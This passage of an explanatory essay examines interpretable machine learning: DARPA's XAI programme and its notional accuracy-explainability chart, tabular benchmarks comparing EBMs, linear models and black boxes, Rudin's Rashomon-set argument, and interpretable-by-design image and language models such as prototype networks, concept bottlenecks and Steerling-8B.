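An obvious reason for these methods to spread is that they don't require changing the model. Molnar and colleagues point to another reason, which is that machine-learning practitioners commonly try many types of model and keep whichever predicts best. An explanation method tied to one type doesn't suit that routine, but a model-agnostic method can be added at the end to whichever model they choose.

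Software also helped make explaining black boxes the field's main task. By 2020, R and Python both had open-source explanation packages, and large technology companies offered their own tools. Rudin complained in 2018 that standard toolkits offered little for interpretable models and that new researchers learned deep learning but not interpretable machine learning. European data protection law, adopted in 2016, also increased interest in explanations.

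The methods' design and dates are documented, but how much each reason contributed to their popularity is a matter of judgement. Rudin, and Molnar and colleagues, were describing a field they worked in and did not survey the people who adopted LIME or SHAP.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA announced its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme on 10 August 2016. It aimed to create new or modified machine-learning techniques that would produce "explainable models". Combined with good explanations, these models were supposed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The programme was meant for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue.

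Slides by David Gunning, the programme's manager, show that DARPA expected to fund about 8 to 12 development teams, each with $800,000 to $2 million a year. Another team would study the psychology of explanation. The programme began in May 2017 with 11 development teams and a four-year schedule. At the planned rates, those teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

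The announcement described three strategies for making models explainable:

- **Deep explanation** meant modifying deep learning so that networks learned more understandable features or generated explanations. It also covered visualising the layers of a network and training a second network to explain the first.
- **Interpretable models** meant learning models with a more readable or causal structure. One of DARPA's examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that Rudin had helped to develop.
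- **Model induction** meant experimenting with any model as a black box and inferring an approximate, explainable one. DARPA's example was LIME.

DARPA said it was important to pursue all three, but did not expect them to perform equally well. It wrote in the announcement that there was "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and that interpretable models were worth pursuing even if their performance was "less than optimal".

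Gunning's slides illustrated this tension with a chart that became well known. It plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees at the opposite end, and methods such as random forests and Bayesian networks between them. Rudin objects that no data went into the chart and that neither axis has a scale. It is also unclear what a version based on data would compare. She doubts anyone would think it fair to compare the 1984 CART algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

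DARPA always presented the chart as a sketch, not a measurement. The slides label it "notional", as do Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report. They also soften the wording slightly, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's 2021 briefing on the programme's results, shows the chart again with the same label. DARPA had treated the trade-off as a starting assumption and was still illustrating it with a sketch four years into the programme. Rudin thinks that belief in the trade-off led many researchers to give up on interpretable models without trying. That is plausible, but the belief was common long before the chart.

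### Did the programme sideline interpretable models?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) blame DARPA for much of the field's direction. They write that its programme funded post-hoc techniques "like LIME and Grad-CAM" and pushed such work into the mainstream, while inherently interpretable architectures became "somewhat of an afterthought".

DARPA may have sped up the growth of post-hoc research, but it didn't start it. According to Molnar and colleagues, interest in the field was already growing by 2015. LIME appeared six months before DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, and the announcement cites it as existing work. Grad-CAM was also public before the programme began in May 2017, although one of the funded teams, led by Raytheon BBN, did use it.

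The plan also had a separate strategy for interpretable models, and Gunning's slides show a group of "interpretable model teams" alongside the groups for deep learning and model induction. The announcement emphasized new learning techniques and mentioned, as a further possibility, that a good interface could make existing models more explainable.

The criticism fits the funded work better. Gunning and Aha describe what each team was building, which allows a rough sorting:

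| Main approach | Teams |
|---|---|
| Explaining a trained model | Charles River Analytics, Raytheon BBN, Texas A&M, Rutgers |
| Building a more interpretable model | UCLA, University of Texas at Dallas |
| A mixture, or a modified neural network | UC Berkeley, Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon, SRI |

Some of these placements are debatable. Carnegie Mellon, for example, was developing both inherently explainable policies for AI agents and methods for explaining existing black-box ones. But only two of the 11 teams worked mainly on interpretable models. Texas at Dallas used a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees, and UCLA combined neural networks with structured graphs of scenes and events. None of the 11 was mainly developing scoring systems or GAMs.

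DARPA's choice of test problems probably had a lot to do with the focus on black boxes. It asked teams to classify events in multimedia data, such as video, or to control simulated autonomous systems, such as drones. Teams could supplement images and video with tabular data, but the main tasks were those where deep learning was already strong and the established interpretable models were hard to use. A programme built around medical records or loan applications would have given those models a much better chance. The technical results that Turek highlighted in 2021 were also mostly about neural networks, including image classifiers, a medical imaging system and self-driving cars.

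DARPA's clearest influence was on the field's name. Gunning and Aha say the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to stress explanations for users and the psychology behind them. By 2020 people associated the abbreviation "XAI" with the programme, so *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* used "explainable AI" for the wider field instead. Both names emphasise explanations, which may have made post-hoc work seem more central than DARPA's own plan did. We can't know how the field would have developed without the programme.

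### The same approach with language models

As with image networks, developers trained large language models to perform well, and others then tried to work out what was happening inside. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, the activations must contain that information. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the activations without anyone specifying them in advance. With both tools, researchers train a second model to study a finished language model.

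Cost is a likely reason that explaining black boxes became the field's main task. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model, but many researchers can download one and train a probe on it. Researchers who wanted a model designed to be readable from the start would have to pay to train it and then show that it could compete with existing ones.

Afroogh and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from the explanations they criticise because its purpose is to understand the model, not to win a user's trust. Its aims differ from LIME's, but it has also kept many researchers working on models that were trained without any requirement to be readable.

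## Do black-box models predict better on tabular data?

On most tabular datasets, the best black-box models predict better than the best readable ones. The difference is often tiny in problems such as lending, but in at least one engineering problem a black box cuts the error almost in half. The gap also depends on the readable model, because a modern GAM is far more accurate than a linear formula on many datasets.

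### What Rudin claims

Rudin calls the idea behind DARPA's chart, that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, a myth. On tabular data, she writes, if the features are meaningful and the data has been preprocessed, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers, such as deep networks, boosted trees and random forests, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists.

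She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. A model for images or speech starts from pixels or sound samples and has to build useful features from them, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. In a table of patient records, people have already done much of that work by deciding what to record.

The claim is qualified with "often", so a few datasets on which black-box models predict better would not refute it. Measuring how often they predict better, and by how much, is more useful.

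Much of Rudin's evidence comes from projects she worked on. One was a large effort to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same fixed dataset. Another was a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model that needed no separate explanation. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data.

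Rudin also distrusts many published comparisons. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement over existing methods. Researchers therefore have an incentive to leave out strong baselines, tune competing methods badly, or skip datasets where their own method does poorly. If she is right, the published differences between algorithms are larger than the real ones.

### COMPAS against three rules

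Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. She compares it with the three-rule list that CORELS learned from Broward County records.

On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the rule list flag about the same share of the people who were later arrested (the true positive rate) and about the same share of those who were not (the false positive rate). COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, while the rule list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

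The extra inputs can also do harm. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, in a survey with 130 entries, compared with about 3% in a survey with three.

The example is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it provides little evidence on whether complex models predict better, because COMPAS is secret but probably not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm. The example therefore compares a simple model learned from data with a probably simple model designed by hand.

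Rudin also cites two more relevant studies, one of them her own, that compared standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones for predicting recidivism. She reports that the two kinds of method were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime. This supports her claim for recidivism, though rearrest may be unusually hard for any model to predict.

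### Which readable model?

A fair test of the trade-off needs good interpretable models as well as good black-box models. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) concentrated on GAMs in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that they found strong evidence against the trade-off, but used a narrow set of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model. Their method of scoring interpretability also gave odd results, such as a low rank for decision trees.

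*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is a much larger comparison, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 real datasets. Nine of the methods predict a number (regression) and seven predict one of two classes (classification). Some algorithms, including the EBM, appear in both groups. The study shows how much the interpretable models differ from one another, but it has no black-box baseline, so it cannot measure any loss in predictive performance from using an interpretable model.

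In regression, the interpretable models differ a lot in performance. EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. A test on the raw scores found no significant difference between the two. Plain linear models were at the lower end. A researcher who compares a neural network only with linear regression will therefore tend to overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

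In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that the study found no stable ranking. A dataset's size, number of features and class balance did not predict which method would do best, so an analyst has to try several.

Two results complicate the usual arguments about the trade-off. The first concerns Rudin's complaint that CART may miss the best tree. The study included GOSDT, an algorithm she helped develop that searches for an optimal small tree. On these datasets, GOSDT's trees were easier to read than ordinary ones because they had far fewer nodes, but they were very slightly less accurate.

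The second result does look like a trade-off. Adding squares, cubes and products of features to a linear regression made it more accurate, but the formula had many more terms and was harder to follow. Symbolic regression had a similar problem on larger datasets. Its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support more detail, and its performance declined relative to other methods. The study attributes this decline to the penalty on long formulas, because tripling the time limit on ten of these datasets made almost no difference.

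The study also limited each EBM to two terms for pairs of features, so its results probably understate how well a larger EBM can predict.

### How often black boxes win

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing black-box baseline. It tested 16 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks, on 51 datasets. The researchers chose these by hand from 1,053 datasets from earlier research, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and anything too small. The chosen datasets have between about 500 and 250,000 training rows.

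The design addresses some of Rudin's complaints about published comparisons. Each tunable model was run with its default settings and up to 200 random ones, and the range of settings for the EBM came from its developers. EBMs could also train past the one-hour limit that stopped other models, though this affected few runs.

TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Two models "play" each other on a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A difference of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

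1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

for the higher-rated model. Erickson and colleagues fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so the paper also reports how much lower the best method's error was than each model's on each dataset, averaged over all 51. Even the top-rated model has a gap because it isn't the best method on every dataset.

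| Model | Elo | Average error gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (tuned, ensembled) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees (tuned, ensembled) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (tuned) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| EBM (tuned, ensembled) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM (tuned) | 1236 | 15.0% |
| EBM (default) | 1202 | 16.0% |
| Random forest (default) | 1000 | 21.0% |
| Linear or logistic regression (tuned, ensembled) | 919 | 30.6% |

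"Ensembled" means that the final prediction is a weighted average over several versions of the model with different settings.

RealMLP is rated 277 points above the best EBM, so it should have the lower error on about 83% of datasets. The EBM should beat the default random forest on about 84% of datasets, and a tuned and ensembled forest, rated 1201, on about 63%. A readable model can therefore now compete with the forests that Breiman recommended, but newer black boxes predict better still.

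The linear models did much worse, and were rated below the default forest even after tuning and ensembling. This counts against Rudin's claim that simple models, such as logistic regression, often perform as well as complex ones. But her claim is about carefully preprocessed data, and Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering beyond what each dataset already contained. An analyst could make logistic regression more competitive by, for instance, replacing age with a few well-chosen age bands.

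### How much they win by

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena uses AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column below shows the highest AUC of any individual model, in any configuration.

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best individual model |
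|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (150,000 borrowers) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the first task, which uses the home-equity loan data from the FICO contest, the best black box correctly orders two more pairs of borrowers per thousand than the GAM. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs on different splits of the data. This supports Rudin's account of the contest if the interpretable model is a GAM, but logistic regression was further behind.

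These examples are fairly typical. On 16 of 21 yes-or-no tasks in the 30-task benchmark, the EBM scored within 0.01 of the best individual model. Even logistic regression nearly matched the best model on a few small datasets. At predicting which of 748 people would give blood again, it scored 0.755, compared with 0.743 for the EBM and 0.756 for the best model.

Small differences in AUC can matter when the scores are close to 1. For airline satisfaction, the EBM ranks 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly three times the best model's 0.5%.

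The gaps vary more when the model predicts a number. The measure here is root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, and a lower score is better.

| Task | Linear regression | EBM | Best individual model | Error reduction from EBM to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,499 (the EBM) | none |
| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.12 | 6% |
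| Diamond prices | 1,144 | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44% |

The EBM had the lowest error of any individual model for insurance costs, though its lead was well within the variation between splits. For wing noise, it was slightly worse than the default random forest, which scored 1.90. A likely reason is that the noise depends on combinations of three or more features, and an EBM has terms only for single features and pairs. A shortage of curves can't be the cause, because the dataset has only five input features.

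In all ten examples, the EBM closes more than 60% of the gap between the linear model and the best model. Most of a black box's advantage over a linear model therefore seems to come from curved effects and simple interactions, which people can plot.

A bank could use an EBM for the first loan task with almost no loss of accuracy, but an engineer who needs accurate noise predictions would lose a lot. The 14.4% average combines cases like these two, so neither should base their choice on it.

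### Can people still read an ensembled EBM?

The EBM's best rating comes from averaging many EBMs, and it is unclear whether the averaged model is still interpretable. Erickson and colleagues measured accuracy but did not assess readability, though the question can be partly answered with algebra.

Suppose that an ensemble gives model k the weight wₖ, and that model k has the curve fₖᵢ for feature i. The combined prediction of a number is

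Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ fₖᵢ(xᵢ) = Σᵢ [ Σₖ wₖ fₖᵢ(xᵢ) ]

(leaving out constants and pair terms). The expression in square brackets depends only on feature i, so it is a single curve. Averaging a hundred additive models therefore gives another additive model, which a reader can still view as one plot per feature.

Pair terms also combine in this way, but the algorithm may pick different pairs under different settings. The merged model contains every pair that any member uses, so it may have many more heat maps than any single member.

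In classification, a GAM adds up its curves and then converts the total into a probability. If the ensemble averages these probabilities, as is common, the result is no longer exactly a sum of curves. Averaging the totals before converting them avoids this problem but may change the accuracy slightly.

Even the "tuned" EBM in the table is an average, because TabArena trains most models eight times on overlapping parts of the data and combines them. Someone who accepts this averaging but rejects the further ensembling would use the EBM's rating of 1236, which raises RealMLP's expected win rate against it from 83% to 87%. The further ensembling therefore accounts for only a small part of the EBM's performance.

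### Tabular foundation models

The strongest competitors have changed since TabArena appeared in June 2025. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A user gives it a new dataset's labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it makes predictions without further training on that dataset.

An early version of one such model, TabPFNv2, led by a wide margin on the 33 TabArena datasets that were small enough for it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a successor with 220 million parameters that can handle a million rows. The TabPFN-3.5 family came first among 89 methods on TabArena. Its most accurate version beat the best model that isn't a foundation model on 96% of the data splits, and the best rival foundation model on 57%. The top ten were all foundation models or AutoML systems, which automatically tune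 and combine many models.

The EBM was well behind the best conventional models in 2025, and foundation models now beat those conventional models almost every time. The gap between the EBM and the most accurate black box has therefore almost certainly widened. Subtracting the EBM's 2025 Elo rating from a 2026 one would not measure the change, because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the table.

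The 96% figure also doesn't measure the size of each win. If most of the remaining error is random, a new model can win on nearly every split while barely improving the predictions.

TabArena covers only data that can sensibly be split at random into training and test rows. A hospital might instead need predictions for later years, or for patients at a site that contributed no training data. On BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases, Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. TabPFN-3.5 matched its best competitors on grouped and time-ordered data when the largest tables were excluded.

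*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested changed conditions differently, by leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data. EBMs and symbolic regression remained among the best readable methods for regression. This test included no black boxes and the other concentrated on them, so the two tests don't show whether readable models lose more or less accuracy than black boxes when conditions change.

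### Why an accurate simple model might exist

A few curves or rules can predict nearly as well as a large neural network. Rudin's explanation is based on how many good models a dataset allows. It does not rely on the world being simple, which is another possible explanation.

She uses the idea of a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, it contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

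R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε }

Here "loss" is the model's error on the data. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F with an error rate of 21% or less.

The argument then has three steps:

1. A finite dataset cannot single out one model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well.
2. If this set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate closely.
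3. The simpler function is then also in the set, which makes it both accurate and interpretable.

Rudin's evidence for the first step is that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. If random forests, neural networks and support vector machines all do about equally well, there must be several good models and may be many more. She presents this part as a suspicion and refers to work with Semenova and Parr for a more formal treatment.

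Noise in the outcomes strengthens the argument, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a model would have error rate e if every label were correct, but chance flips a share ρ of the labels. The model is now wrong when it would have been right and the label flipped, or when it would have been wrong and the label did not flip. Its measured error is

(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The difference between two models' measured error rates therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a black box has a 2% error rate on clean labels and a simple model has 7%. If random noise flips 30% of the labels, their measured error rates become 30.8% and 32.8%. The gap falls from five points to two, so with a tolerance of three points, the simple model now falls within the Rashomon set.

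Flipped labels only roughly imitate real uncertainty, but the effect is similar when an outcome depends on events that the data do not record. One borrower may repay a loan while another with an identical file defaults. No model can tell them apart from their files, so a more complicated model has less room to improve on a simple one's predictions.

TabArena's results partly fit this explanation. The gaps were tiny for loan default, which depends on future events, and large for wing noise, a physical quantity measured under controlled conditions. But the EBM did nearly as well as the best model on concrete, also a physical measurement, and badly on coupons, where the outcome is a human choice. So besides noise in the data, the shape of the relationship matters, particularly whether it involves combinations of many features.

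### When the argument fails

A large Rashomon set may not contain a particular type of readable model. Suppose a label is "yes" when an odd number of three independent, evenly split yes-or-no features are present. Many large networks can compute this label perfectly. An EBM with curves and pair terms can do no better than guessing, because knowing any one or two of the features leaves the answer at 50–50. A decision tree with eight leaves, which is also readable, can compute the label exactly.

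The same example shows that an algorithm can miss a correct tree even when one exists. An algorithm like CART chooses one split at a time, based on how much that split immediately improves the predictions. No first split on any of the three features improves them, so CART can stop before it builds the correct tree. A search over whole trees would find it.

Such searches can be extremely large. Rudin describes a scoring system in which each feature gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, so 20 features allow 21²⁰ possible systems, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Her methods rule out most candidates without examining them. CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and another of her algorithms can find optimal or nearly optimal scoring systems within minutes for a moderate number of features. She still calls the computation a "formidable" obstacle, and an analyst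 can avoid it by using a standard black-box package.

The Rashomon argument also depends on the tolerance, ε. A hospital that sets ε at one percentage point may have thousands of models to choose from, while an advertising company that profits from every tenth of a point may have far fewer. A larger dataset also makes it easier to distinguish a slightly better model from a slightly worse one, which reduces the uncertainty that Rudin's argument relies on. Some uncertainty will remain if the outcome itself is partly random.

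When many models are equally good, a small change to the data may make an algorithm choose a completely different one. Critics see this instability as a weakness of decision trees. Rudin sees it as an advantage, because an expert can choose the tree that makes the most sense without losing accuracy, but she acknowledges that other researchers in the field disagree. A readable tree chosen this way shows how it makes predictions, but it is weak evidence about what causes the outcome, since another tree with different features might predict equally well.

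### Improving the data as well as the model

Benchmarks usually give every algorithm the same fixed table. Rudin argues that this leaves out a major benefit of readable models. In practice, analysts look at a model's results, notice something wrong with the data, correct it and train again. If a readable model makes problems easier to spot, it may lead to better predictions after several rounds of correction, even if it is slightly less accurate at first.

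Her example is again the New York electrical grid. The project's data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. Changing the algorithm made little difference, but predictions improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, because it corrected errors and discovered that some of its assumptions about how the data arose were false. The most accurate predictors at the end were sparse models built on features the team had developed during the project.

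This is a plausible account of how such projects work, and TabArena cannot test it because Erickson and colleagues left out feature engineering, which they note could change the rankings. But the New York project is one case, described by a researcher who took part in it, and no second team tried the same task with black boxes and post-hoc explanations.

Post-hoc methods can also reveal faulty data, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Rudin concedes the same about a neural network for chest X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was relying on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. A proper test would give one team interpretable models and another team black boxes with explanations, let both revise the data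 for several rounds, and compare their final predictions on new cases.

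## Can models for images and language be interpretable by design?

The interpretable models that do well on tabular data need columns with a clear meaning, such as age or income, which photographs and text lack. Researchers have nevertheless built partly interpretable image and language models, with drawbacks ranging from a few points of lost accuracy to hundreds of times more compute. In nearly all of them, a deep network that nobody can follow still does most of the computation.

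### Why pixels and words are harder

An analyst could fit a GAM to photographs but would learn little from it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the model would have a curve for each. One curve might show how the brightness of a pixel near the top left affects the chance that the photo shows a sparrow. The curve is uninformative because that pixel shows sky instead of wing if the bird sits slightly further to the right.

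A word means more than a pixel does, but its meaning depends on the words around it. "Bank" may refer to a river or a lender, and "not" can reverse the meaning of the rest of a sentence. A model with one curve per word could not represent this dependence.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that linear models, decision trees and additive models assume their inputs are already concepts people share. That assumption fails by default for images and text. A readable model for such data therefore has to turn the raw input into parts that people recognise, then combine those parts in a way people can follow. A simple weighted sum can do the combining, but extracting the parts usually takes a deep network, and most objections to these models concern that network.

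### Prototype networks

A prototype network justifies a classification by pointing to similar training examples. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, identifies a bird in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photo into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region.
2. The model compares every region with a set of prototypes. Each prototype is the feature vector of a real patch from a training photo, such as the head of one species.
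3. For each prototype, the model keeps the score of the region that matches it best.
4. It multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

A person can inspect everything after the first step by looking at the matched patches side by side and seeing how many points each match added. Chen and colleagues reported that this design lowered accuracy on bird photos by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary network built on the same convolutional layers.

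But the unreadable first step determines what counts as similar. A viewer may see two red heads and assume that the colour produced the match, when the network was responding to texture or to blur from file compression. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly by adding barely visible changes to a photo. The experiment shows that a convincing pair of patches is weak evidence about why the network matched them. It doesn't show that most matches are wrong, because ordinary photos don't contain such changes.

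### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change the basic operation of a neural network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by its weights w, and the result depends on the angle between the two. A B-cos unit uses weights of length 1 and raises the cosine of that angle to a power B:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign of the cosine

With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81 and one of 0.3 gives 0.09, so the ratio between a good match and a poor one rises from three to nine. To produce a large output, the weights have to line up with the input patterns that matter for the task.

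For any image, each B-cos unit multiplies its input by a fixed set of numbers. The whole network then reduces to a single matrix for that image, and the contributions of the pixels add up to the output. This matrix summarizes the network's computation exactly, whereas LIME's summary is an approximation. The relevant row of the matrix often resembles the object when displayed as a picture.

In Böhle and colleagues' tests, B-cos versions of common networks were nearly as accurate as the originals on ImageNet. Later work extended the idea to language. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, researchers build the language version by converting a pretrained model's operations and fine-tuning it, rather than training from scratch.

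However, the matrix shows only which pixels mattered for one image. A different image has a different matrix, and the design doesn't show people the rule that produces these matrices.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model gives the intermediate parts names. One network g predicts concepts from the input, and a second, usually simple, function f computes the answer from those concepts alone:

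input x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → output ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and it minimises two losses together:

loss(ŷ, correct answer) + λ × loss(ĉ, correct concepts)

The constant λ sets the weight given to the concepts. Designers can also train the two parts separately, so that the error in the final answer does not affect the concept predictions.

Koh and colleagues, who formalised the design in 2020, tested it on photos of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of photos. The bottleneck's error rate was 19.9% when they trained its two parts together and 24.0% when they trained them independently. On knee X-rays, the bottlenecks predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than the ordinary network did. A doctor can correct a concept that the model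 got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

Predicting from concepts alone can reduce accuracy. The concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. If two species have the same 112 attributes, a model that uses only those attributes cannot tell them apart.

The model can sometimes tell two species apart even when they share the same concepts, because the concept scores are not yes-or-no values. Suppose both species have black wings, and the concept network gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The output function can learn that 0.97 indicates the second species, so the score labeled "black wings" also encodes the species. This is called leakage, and it makes the readable part of the model misleading. Joint training encourages leakage because any hidden information that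 helps the final answer reduces the total loss. Leakage may account for some of the four-point advantage of joint training on the bird photos.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would block this particular route, though it would reduce accuracy somewhat. But Mahinpei and colleagues, who described the problem in 2021, found that the obvious fixes did not fully work.

Another response is to use a hybrid model, which adds a side channel to openly carry information the concepts miss. The model is trained to use the named concepts as much as possible. The side channel recovers accuracy, but part of each prediction then bypasses those concepts.

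The concept labels can also be unreliable. Paying people to label concepts is expensive, so developers often use another AI model instead. Barbiero and colleagues tested three vision-language models commonly used for this by showing them the same handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often ranked the shades wrongly, and two of them sometimes changed their answers when the images swapped sides. For one of those two, the researchers recovered the correct ranking without retraining the model by matching each image to the nearest of several prototypes ordered by redness. The model's internal features therefore contained the right information, and the fault was probably in how it turned them into answers.

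### Sparse weights and other designs for language

*Weight-sparse transformers* take a different approach that uses no named concepts. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) presents models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The few remaining connections tend to form small circuits that a person can trace. One such circuit determines whether a string in computer code ends with a single or a double quotation mark.

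The researchers measured the benefit by pruning sparse and dense models down to the smallest circuit that could still do a task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

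Gao and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model with comparable ability. They also noted that the method gives up some capability and is hard to scale. Researchers could train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their internal states, so that circuits in the sparse model help explain the dense one. The interpretable model would then serve as a post-hoc tool. Even a sparse model used on its own needs analysis after training, because someone still has to find its circuits and work out what they do.

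In their survey, Gao and colleagues sort designs for language models into five groups: transparent functions (including GAMs and B-cos), alignment with named concepts, separable internal representations, explicit modules, and sparsity. The third group includes the Backpack model, which gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Someone can edit one sense of a word without changing the others. The weights still come from an ordinary transformer, and a sum of fixed senses may be too simple for some combinations of words.

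The fourth group covers mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. Many large language models use this design, but standard versions choose experts to balance the computing load, so an expert need not correspond to any topic or task. The fifth group includes gated units, a standard component of current transformers. A model can therefore belong to one of the survey's categories and still be almost entirely opaque. Most of the designs intended to be interpretable had been tested only at small or moderate scale.

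### Steerling-8B: a language model with 33,000 named concepts

Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, is the main exception. Barbiero and colleagues call it the largest concept-based model currently available. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in showing that interpretability requires little sacrifice.

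The first obstacle was the lack of a suitable set of concepts. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

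Nine people looked at words typical of 100 of the concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and rejected 17%. When people compared names for 34 of the concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This evidence suggests that the names are reasonable, but the sample was very small and many concepts may be hard to recognise.

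The concept layer sits just before the output. By then, an ordinary 32-layer transformer has turned the text into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. The layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is a weighted sum of the vectors for the named concepts.
- u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels.
- ε is the leftover, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the other two.

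The model scores each possible next token y by multiplying h by a vector W for that token. Because this step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score of y = k·W + u·W + ε·W

The first term splits into one number per named concept. If the model is about to write "goal", a reader can see how many points came from a football concept and how many from a business-planning concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

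Training adds three penalties to the usual language loss. The first penalizes wrong concept predictions. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model calculates the chance that at least one token has the concept by multiplying the chances that each token lacks it and subtracting the result from 1. The second penalty trains the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, and the third discourages overlap between the two. Early in training, the team also replaced the model's concept predictions with the labels, then gradually reduced this substitution. This limits leakage because information hidden in the predicted scores does not reach the output while the labels are in use.

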